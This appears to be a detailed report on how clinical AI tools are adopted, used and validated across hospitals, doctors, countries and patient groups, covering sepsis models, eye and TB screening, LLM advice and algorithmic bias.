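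Community health workers elsewhere may have much more to gain. In *Measuring Knowledge of Community Health Workers at the Last Mile in Liberia*, 155 workers assessed three written cases in 2019. They identified both the illness and its severity in only 26% of the pneumonia cases and 34% of the diarrhoea cases, and they made the most mistakes on danger signs. The scores are not directly comparable with those from Rwanda, because these cases were harder than the referral decisions tested there. But they suggest that community health programmes differ widely, and that some could gain from any tool that reliably prompts workers to check for danger signs, whether or not it uses AI.

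More recent studies have not yet settled the question. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a system for monitoring illnesses with fever agreed closely with village health workers in four districts. This suggests that the software is not wildly wrong, but a tool that always agrees with its user cannot correct mistakes. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, November 2026) compared health workers' answers to patients' questions in Nigeria with and without help from ChatGPT-3.5. Reviewers preferred the answers written with its help, as an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, also reported. Like the Rwandan ratings, these preferences do not measure effects on patients' health.

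Miller counts 44 AI programmes for community health workers in low- and middle-income countries, 23 of which include an LLM. Researchers have rigorously evaluated only a handful. Miller notes that the models in the LLM trials are already obsolete.

### What newer models could change

Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Officers found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient, so alerts had to arrive within moments. Models with better reasoning were too slow at the time. A newer model could be both faster and more accurate, and might have caught errors that GPT-4o missed. The review of red alerts could not reveal those errors because it covered only visits where an alert appeared. In Kano, where more than a third of the LLM's suggestions pointed away from the physician's plan, better advice could plausibly have helped more.

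A better model would not by itself make clinicians take its advice. In Nairobi, the panel considered 92% of the red alerts sound or mostly sound, so perfect alerts would have added at most 8 sound ones per 100. Officers did not fully follow about 80 per 100. In the study by Wu and colleagues, American physicians who used GPT-5.4 also left out many of its useful recommendations. In Kano, a stronger model might even have been riskier in one respect, if health workers who could not tell good suggestions from bad had come to trust it more.

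Newer models could also ask better questions about what the clinician has left out. But answering them takes time, and the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes. In early testing, AI Consult flagged so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the threshold for flagging them. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too great a change in how officers worked.

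Software can sometimes help collect missing clinical facts, though no model can feel a patient's abdomen. Miller describes safe+natal, a tool in Guatemala that uses computer vision to read blood-pressure monitors and ultrasound devices. Health workers there needed reliable measurements more than feedback on their notes. In a feasibility trial, the tool increased the detection of blood-pressure disorders in pregnancy.

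The clinics in Nairobi and Kano also had electronic records for the LLM to read, which many rural health workers lack. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a study that lets rural health workers consult an LLM by telephone, since many don't have a smartphone or computer.

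## Who gets the tools, and who uses them?

For AI advice to affect a patient's care, a hospital or clinic has to buy the tool, the clinician has to use it, and the advice has to change a decision. A clinic that keeps its records on paper, for example, can't use software that reads electronic ones. Shortfalls at these steps multiply. If the doctors in one group of clinics are 80% as likely as other doctors to get past each step, AI will change only about half as many of their decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). These differences matter because, in the simple model of advice, a tool widens the gap between two clinicians if the stronger one uses it much more often than the weaker.

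### What hospitals buy

In 2025, 81% of American hospitals used some form of AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), an analysis of 2,203 hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey. Predictive AI, such as a risk score for sepsis, was used by 69% of hospitals, and generative AI, which produces text, by 77%.

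The most common use of this software, at 73% of hospitals, was writing up consultations from recordings, which does not involve advising anyone about a patient. Fewer hospitals used AI for interpreting images (55%), clinical decision support (54%) or recommending treatments (41%). The survey shows whether a hospital has a tool, but not how many of its doctors use it.

The most detailed breakdown by type of hospital is in a US government report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which covers predictive AI that works inside the electronic record system.

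| Hospitals compared | Share using predictive AI, 2023 | Share using it, 2024 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system / independent | 81% / 31% | 86% / 37% | 50 → 49 |
| Large / small | 90% / 53% | 96% / 59% | 37 → 37 |
| Urban / rural | 77% / 48% | 81% / 56% | 29 → 25 |
| Market-leading record system / any other | 87% / 48% | 90% / 50% | 39 → 40 |

Every kind of hospital used more AI in 2024 than in 2023, but most of the gaps between them stayed about the same. Large hospitals are now close to 100% adoption, so the gap between them and small hospitals will shrink if small hospitals keep adopting at the same pace.

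Rural hospitals are often also small and independent, which makes it hard to tell what holds them back. Richwine and colleagues compared hospitals that were alike in size, ownership, finances and other respects, and found that an urban location made no difference to whether they used predictive AI. Hospitals that belonged to a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use it, and those with Epic, the market-leading record system, were 21 points more likely. Hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 points more likely than the rest, and those in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely. A rural hospital in a large, profitable system may therefore be better equipped than an independent hospital in a city.

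These adjusted gaps also seem stable. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which used the 2023 and 2024 surveys and a slightly different definition of AI, estimated that system membership added 27 points. It also found that critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote, were 8 points behind others, the same gap that Richwine and colleagues found for predictive AI in 2025. But for generative AI, critical access hospitals trailed by only 3 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Richwine and colleagues suggest that generative tools spread more easily because many do not need structured data from the record system, and because hospitals see note-writing as low-risk.

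Hospitals also differ in whether they check that a tool works on their own patients. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 76% of those in a hospital system had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. A year earlier the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap grew from 22 points to 35. For tests of bias, such as whether false alarms are more common among some groups of patients, the 2024 figures were 62% and 31%.

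Multiplying the rates of use and testing gives a rough estimate that 65% of system hospitals had predictive AI and had tested most of it for accuracy, compared with 15% of independent hospitals. Paige Nong, who led a study of the 2023 survey, suggests that hospitals may skip testing because of cost, a lack of technical staff, or the absence of any requirement, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. All of these figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and only about half of the hospitals answered each survey.

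Billing records avoid that problem, because a claim normally means someone used the tool on a patient. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2025) summarises earlier research that found less use of AI devices at rural and non-teaching hospitals and in lower-income areas. But claims exist only for software with its own billing code, such as automated reading of retina photographs, so they leave out risk scores bundled with the electronic health record system. Most of the research also covers Medicare patients, as *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (2026) points out.

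### Which doctors use them

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. It found that 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. News reports often give the 2026 figure as 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

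Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. A doctor who looks up the recommended treatment for a patient this way is getting decision support, even if no hospital committee has approved the tool.

Doximity, an online network for doctors, asked 3,151 American physicians in 15 specialties whether they used AI in clinical practice. The share who did rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. Over both periods combined, it was 61% among physicians aged 30 and under, 57% among those in their thirties and forties, 55% among those in their fifties, and lower after 60. Men used AI more than women (57% against 49%). Neurologists used it most, at 64%, compared with 58% of family doctors. Doximity surveyed its own members and offers AI tools, so use may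 be lower across the profession as a whole, but the differences between groups are probably more reliable.

These differences are much smaller than the 49-point gap between independent and system hospitals. Where doctors work seems to matter more than their age. In the AMA survey, the share of physicians with any training in AI ranged from 55% to 79% across types of practice and hardly differed by age.

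Some doctors might avoid the tools for fear of losing their own skills. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Seventy per cent had serious concerns about students and residents, but only 28% about their own skills. Concern about their own skills was higher among physicians in their first ten years of practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 years (21%), and higher in primary care (34%) than in the medical or surgical specialties (about 25%).

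In Doximity's survey, the youngest doctors were the most likely to use AI, so this worry does not seem to be keeping them away from it. If it were, the doctors who gained most in several experiments would be using AI least. Young doctors may worry more because they use AI more, or because they have had less time to build skills they could fall back on.

### Doctors who ignore the advice

Doctors can read an AI tool's output without changing what they do. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, measured how often this happens. At the end of 2025 they invited Denmark's primary care clinics, without mentioning AI, to a survey about treating infections. They analysed the answers of 372 physicians from 346 clinics, more than a fifth of the clinics in the country.

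Each physician read six invented cases of a possible urinary tract infection. For each case, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a test result and answered both questions again. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see results from either a dipstick, which is a strip dipped in urine, or a hypothetical AI tool that combined the dipstick with the patient's medical history. They told both groups that their test gave a positive result for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones.

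The dipstick changed physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less, although the two sources were equally accurate and so should have been equally persuasive.

Most of the shortfall came from physicians who barely responded to the AI. Huang and colleagues called physicians non-adopters if their estimate moved by less than 3 points in at least four of the six cases. By this rule, 34.1% ignored the AI and 6.7% ignored the dipstick, so about 27 of the 34 percentage points reflect something specific to AI. The physicians who did respond to the AI found its positive results as convincing as positive dipsticks.

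They were worse at using negative results. By Bayes' rule, a doctor should multiply the odds of infection by the probability of the test result in infected patients divided by its probability in uninfected ones. This ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one, so a negative result should change a doctor's mind more. The table applies the average responses in the experiment, including those of non-adopters, to a doctor who starts with a 50% estimate of infection.

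| Result | Estimate by Bayes' rule | Typical estimate after the dipstick | Typical estimate after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick helps rule out an infection, but nobody has taught them an equivalent rule for an AI tool, and knowing the tool's accuracy was not enough for them to work it out. As a result, they were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.037).

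Some physicians also counted the same evidence twice. In a further set of cases, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, with a reminder that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. A positive dipstick therefore added little or no information, but prescriptions almost doubled compared with similar cases where they saw only a positive AI result. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar mistake among radiologists who treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

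### Are the best doctors the ones who adopt?

AI would widen the gap between doctors if the best ones adopted it and the others ignored it. Huang and colleagues could test this because Danish registers record how each clinic practises. Doctors who did not adopt AI worked in clinics that used less technology. These clinics held more consultations by telephone and fewer by email or video, and did less microscopy.

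Non-adopters were otherwise similar to adopters, with no clear differences in age, sex, clinic size, location or familiarity with generative AI. Nor did they differ in how often their clinics prescribed antibiotics, how often they chose drugs that guidelines hold in reserve, or how many of their patients went to hospital with urinary infections that good primary care might have prevented. Adopters tended to mention that the tool used more data than they had, while non-adopters tended to mention distrust of AI or not knowing how the tool reached its result.

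If good and bad doctors are equally likely to ignore a tool, the average gap between them should still narrow. This fits Jackson and colleagues' review, in which experts either accepted advice less often than non-experts or showed no clear difference.

But indifference to AI keeps variation higher than it could be, even when it is equally common among more and less accurate doctors. Take the earlier example of a tool that lifts doctors from 50% and 70% accuracy to 65% and 75%. If half of all doctors start at each level and everyone uses the tool, the variance in their accuracy falls from 100 to 25 squared percentage points. If a third of the doctors at each level ignore the tool, the variance falls only to 72. The average gap between the two groups still narrows, but most of the possible reduction in variance is lost, and a patient's care now also depends on whether the doctor trusts AI.

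The experiment also gives some support to a different worry, that AI will widen the gap between clinics that already use a lot of technology and those that don't. Clinics that use more technology do not necessarily provide better care, at least on the Danish measures of prescribing.

The evidence on doctors' quality covers only one disease and measures whole clinics, some of which have several doctors. If half of the physicians saw the AI, a comparison between the better and worse halves of that group has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in adoption. The tool was also imaginary, and the physicians never found out whether it had been right. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists who received feedback over time rejected AI less often but did not stop rejecting it.

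Doctors elsewhere may have other reasons for ignoring AI. None of the Danish physicians mentioned legal liability, and Denmark compensates injured patients without blaming individual doctors. When the AMA asked American physicians which of seven regulatory measures would most increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear rules on liability first.

### Free tools

Free software removes one reason poorer hospitals fall behind. Vennare (2026) reports in the April newsletter article *Clinical AI Hits a Tipping Point* that OpenAI has launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for US healthcare providers and is meant to help with research, documentation and care. A doctor at an independent hospital that has bought no AI software could use it as easily as one at a large teaching hospital. OpenEvidence, a rival assistant, answers doctors' questions from the medical literature.

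Doctors seem to be turning to AI for such questions. The share of physicians in Doximity's surveys who used AI to search the literature rose from 22% in April 2025 to 35% in January 2026. If many of these doctors work in hospitals without their own decision support, the hospital surveys overstate the gap in access to advice.

However, free tools have disadvantages that hospital systems avoid. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patients' privacy when using AI tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for tools it had provided. Many also wanted AI to work smoothly inside the record system. A separate tool has only the information the doctor types into it, and gives advice only when the doctor thinks to ask.

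The doctors who most need correcting may not know that they do, which could limit how much AI narrows variation in the quality of care. Doctors have to open a free chatbot themselves. The first version of AI Consult at Penda Health worked the same way, and clinical officers often did not open it. A free chatbot may therefore help doctors most if they already know when they are unsure.

Free tools also do less to narrow the gap between countries, because users still need an internet connection, electricity and a record system. Language may be a smaller obstacle, since the best LLMs in the Rwandan comparison outperformed local clinicians even in Kinyarwanda.

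Doctors in rich countries can lose access too. Di Bello and Angioni (2026), in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, describe reports that OpenEvidence was unavailable in the European Union and the United Kingdom by 10 May 2026. The reports were mostly second-hand, and some linked this to regulatory uncertainty. Di Bello and Angioni warn against treating the reports as proof that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, was the cause.

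If the reports are right, the withdrawal leaves European and American doctors with different tools, whatever their hospitals can afford. The effect on patients depends on whether the tool improves care, which is uncertain. Di Bello and Angioni argue that doctors may be less careful with a system that cites journals and looks professional than with an ordinary chatbot, even though such a system can misrepresent a genuine source. Citations misled some dermatologists in this way in Chanda and colleagues' study.

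### Did late adopters catch up before?

Electronic health records are the closest precedent in American hospitals, and they show how long it can take slower hospitals to catch up. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018, according to the US government's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (2026) describes how small, rural and independent hospitals were slower at first. By 2024 more than 99% of hospitals had a certified system, and Kobus-McAllister reports in *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels* that little variation remained by size, ownership or location.

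A 2009 U.S. law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records, and 98% of them took part, receiving a total of $21.8 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* (2026).

Late adopters did not fully catch up. In 2015, when about four in five hospitals had at least a basic record system, critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use their records to measure performance or to involve patients in their care (study reported by AHA, 2017). Gaps in the more advanced functions persisted after 2015. The payments had rewarded hospitals for completing set processes, such as collecting data, but did little to encourage them to use the data in making decisions. AI decision support is an advanced function of this kind, and the widening gap in local testing resembles the earlier gap between having a record system and using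 it well.

Generative AI is spreading faster than electronic records did. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it inside their record system in 2024, and by 2025 the share was 61%. In 2024, 54% of major teaching hospitals used it, compared with 26% of non-teaching ones. More than half of small hospitals had neither adopted it nor planned to within a year. At this pace, the hospitals that are behind could catch up in a few years without payments on the scale of those under the 2009 law.

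However, a hospital's electronic records system now influences whether it gets AI. Nearly every hospital has electronic records, but those with the market-leading system are far more likely to use AI than the others. A small hospital that bought a cheaper system ten years ago may have to wait for its supplier to offer AI, pay for a separate product, or replace the whole system. Richwine and colleagues think that common technical standards would help by giving outside developers easier access to the records, and that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could pay for AI at rural hospitals.

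An organisation that owns many hospitals can close the gap in access much faster. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, decided to buy colonoscopy devices for all its facilities. An independent hospital has no parent organisation to make that decision or pay for it.

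## Do the tools work equally well in every setting and for every patient?

The same tool can give different results in different hospitals. Software is trained on data from particular places, and other places may have different patients, equipment and records. A camera in a dim room takes darker photographs. A laboratory that returns blood results late leaves the software with less data. Another clinic's patients may have scars from an old disease that look like a new one. External validation, which tests a tool on patients from places that did not supply its training data, shows how much these differences affect its results.

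### The same accuracy, a different alarm

A tool's usefulness depends on how common the disease is, even if the software reads every image equally well. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Doctors can't tell from these two measures alone how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it falls as the disease gets rarer.

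*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Google tool that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. For severe disease, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 patients in three places. The middle row matches the Indian clinics, where 3.7% of patients with readable photographs had severe disease.

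| Share with severe disease | Ill patients flagged | Other patients flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 of 1,000 | 324 of 9,000 | 75% |
| 3.7% | 359 of 370 | 347 of 9,630 | 51% |
| 1% | 97 of 100 | 356 of 9,900 | 21% |

Three in four alarms are right in the first setting, but just over one in five are right in the last, even though the software is equally accurate in both. Doctors in the last setting could reasonably start to ignore the alarms, and the tool would then change less of the care they give.

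### What happened to Epic's sepsis model

Sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place. The best-known American example is a model that Epic, the record-system company, released in 2018 to warn of sepsis. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on adults admitted to their hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

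The Michigan figure was much worse than Epic's own, partly because the two teams defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also treated antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across later external validations.

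In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. They compared the systems using, for each one, the score cutoff that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

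| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, university hospital | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon, university hospital | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, six academic and community hospitals | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, safety-net hospital in Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. Wong and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from local adjustment, because every site had done it. Scores still weren't interchangeable between sites after adjustment. With Emory's alert threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

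The model worked best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor and uninsured patients. Sepsis was rarest there, yet alerts were right more often than in Michigan because specificity was 96%, compared with 83%. If MetroHealth's specificity had also been 83%, about 6% of its alerts would have been right. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. About 60% of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's.

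The AUC excludes a larger share of sepsis cases in Michigan than at Emory. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, the same threshold catches 42% of all cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that a warning would have made little difference.

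Alerts remain a burden everywhere. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Two hospitals that both have the model may therefore have tools of very different quality. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found that several of Epic's models, not only the one for sepsis, had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

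### Eye screening in Thailand and India

The Google eye tool had a different problem in Thailand, where it rejected photographs below a set quality and clinics with few resources often struggled to take good enough ones. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of rejected images at 8% to 39% and mentions poor lighting and weak internet connections.

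The tool performed well on usable photographs. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The tool caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while regional retina specialists reading the same images caught 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. The software could therefore bring specialist-level reading to primary care clinics that can take usable photographs.

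Unreadable photographs were still a problem years later in India, where the tool had screened about 600,000 people by 2023. In a sample of 4,537 photographs that Brant and colleagues checked, the tool rejected 20.9%, whereas eye doctors considered 13.1% unreadable. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Patients with unreadable photographs get a referral, so the tool does not falsely reassure them, but older patients more often have to travel to a specialist for an answer instead of getting one on the spot.

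Every severe case with a readable photograph also got a referral, because the few that the tool graded too low were still graded as moderate disease. The accuracy figures leave out photographs on which the graders could not agree, so they may slightly overstate the tool's accuracy. Google and the Thai company Perceptra now plan to support about a million free screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years.

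Some brands may do much worse than others. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested several tools in India and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. A region that buys a less accurate tool could end up with worse screening than its neighbours, even though they all use AI.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

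Tuberculosis software scores each chest X-ray, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization conditionally recommends the software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, but sets no universal threshold. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), a threshold of 0.5 caught 89% of cases with one product and under half with another.

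The performance of a single product, qXR, also varies widely at that score, as the table shows. The figures come from Chen and colleagues; *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026), which covers a clinic in Mozambique; and *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), which covers 52,835 people screened in Uganda.

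| People screened | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, general public | 79% | 95% |
| Mozambique, patients with advanced HIV | 50% | 92% |
| South Africa, no previous TB | – | 87% |
| South Africa, previous TB | – | 37% |

Advanced HIV weakens the immune response, so TB may leave fainter or less typical marks on the lungs. Old TB leaves scars that look like active disease. The Mozambican figure is uncertain because the laboratory confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses. In Uganda, people who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum, so the figure depends on an assumption that 0.1% of them had TB. If 0.3% did, sensitivity would be only 66%.

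A TB programme can lower the software's threshold to miss fewer cases, if it can pay for the extra tests. In Uganda, a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would raise sensitivity from 79% to 90%, but it would also raise the share of people without TB sent for testing from 5% to 16%. Two programmes with the same software and similar patients could therefore miss very different shares of cases because one has a bigger laboratory budget.

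Separate thresholds for different groups help a little. In Uganda, a score of 0.47 in a man under 40 meant about a 2% chance of TB, while a woman of 40 or over needed a score of 0.89 to have the same chance. With thresholds set this way by age and sex, the software would catch 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 that sent the same number of healthy people for tests. But women of 40 or over with scores between 0.65 and 0.89 would no longer be tested, so the programme would, if anything, find fewer cases among them.

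Thresholds also need resetting after software updates. Chen and colleagues describe an update to Lunit, another TB product, that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. In a programme that kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 46% to 23%. Recalibrating the threshold with local results restored the intended sensitivity of 90%, but did not make the new version significantly better than the old one.

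Clinics without digital X-ray machines may still be able to use AI software that reads X-rays. *Bridging the analog divide* (2026) found that one product, Genki, was more accurate than local human readers even on photographs of printed films, though under tightly controlled conditions.

### Gaps between patient groups

A tool can also treat groups of patients in the same clinic unequally, sometimes because of what its developers trained it to predict. The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), an audit of an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score that automatically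 put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients, so checking its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers and the manufacturer had it predict a combination of cost and health instead, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

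In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models trained on large public datasets were more likely to label ill patients healthy if they were women, Black, Hispanic, young or on Medicaid, the American insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that errors in the labels, together with the use of a single threshold for groups with different rates of disease, could produce such gaps even if the model read everyone's X-rays equally well. The remedy would then be different, but patients wrongly labelled healthy would still miss treatment.

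Some audits have been more reassuring. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted a case only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the audit would not show whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group.

In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published the largest test of eye-screening software, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They compared the results of eight products with human graders' verdicts on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, where 17% of patients are Black and 41% South Asian. The products caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most advanced cases, with little difference between ethnic groups or between richer and poorer areas. False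 alarms varied much more. Depending on the product, between 4% and 61% of healthy patients got one, and for one product the rate differed by 44 percentage points between groups. Since a human would check every flagged image, false alarms would mostly take up graders' time. Only eight of the 25 invited makers took part, and those with weaker products may have declined.

An LLM's advice can change when only the patient's background changes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical facts. The models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than other patients. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often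 for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning justified the differences.

Diagnoses can also change with the patient's background. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models. Changing the patient's background significantly altered the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 58% of cases with Qwen and with Baichuan, and in 26% with the third. In a case of panic attack, Qwen put the right diagnosis among its top three 98% of the time for a patient with little education and 31% of the time for a highly educated one. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025) also found systematic differences among 9,600 nursing care plans from GPT-4.

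Language seems to matter less than these labels, at least with the strongest models. In the Rwandan comparison, those models did almost as well in Kinyarwanda as in English.

Doctors are biased too, but their biases differ, and a patient can sometimes find a less biased doctor. If every doctor in a city consults the same model, all their patients are exposed to the same bias. Care could then vary less between doctors while the gap between groups of patients stayed the same or grew.

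### When the algorithm was fairer

An algorithm can also correct a bias that doctors share. Black patients with arthritis of the knee tend to report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's score accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained signs of damage that the grading system leaves out. Doctors use such grades to decide who gets a new knee, so a better measure might make access to surgery fairer, though the study did not test that.

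Access can matter more than accuracy. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) state that eye-screening software that works without a doctor removes long-standing racial and economic disparities where clinics adopt it, though they acknowledge that adoption is uneven. This effect is plausible because a patient who gets the result at an ordinary clinic visit does not need a second appointment with a specialist, but Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

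Human readers also miss more disease than one might assume. In London, the first human grader caught 99.4% of the most advanced eye disease in the youngest patients but 91.7% in those aged 75 and over.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, found that changing the models' instructions and using algorithms that reduce bias showed some promise, but that both need more testing.

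### Who can afford to check

A hospital can check a tool only if it has enough patients with the condition and someone to confirm who has it. A hospital of any size needs about 370 confirmed cases to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points either way. Michigan's hospital recorded that many cases of sepsis in about five weeks. A small hospital with one case a week would need about seven years, and its supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. The same shortage of data makes it hard to adjust a model to local patients.

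TB programmes face a harder version of this problem. To learn how many cases the software misses, they must test people it has cleared. If 0.1% of those people have TB, it takes about 1,000 sputum tests to find one missed case, and programmes often buy the software because they cannot afford to test everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of those cleared and using the results to estimate the total number of missed cases.

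Someone other than the hospital sometimes pays to monitor a tool. In India, 20 American eye doctors graded photographs from a sample of about 400 each quarter, for a study whose team included Google staff. The study recommends that all makers do such monitoring but calls it costly, and a maker that checks its own product has an obvious interest in the result. In Latin America, according to Sánchez, hospitals usually import these tools without any local clinical evaluation, and a search of four databases found no study from the region that met the review's criteria.

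The places least able to test their tools are therefore the most likely to keep using one that fits poorly, because nobody there will notice. Serving poor patients does not by itself cause the problem, since MetroHealth got the best results of the four sepsis sites. But MetroHealth also has its own research centre for clinical software. Independent American hospitals usually have nothing comparable, and they test their tools much less often than hospitals in large systems do.

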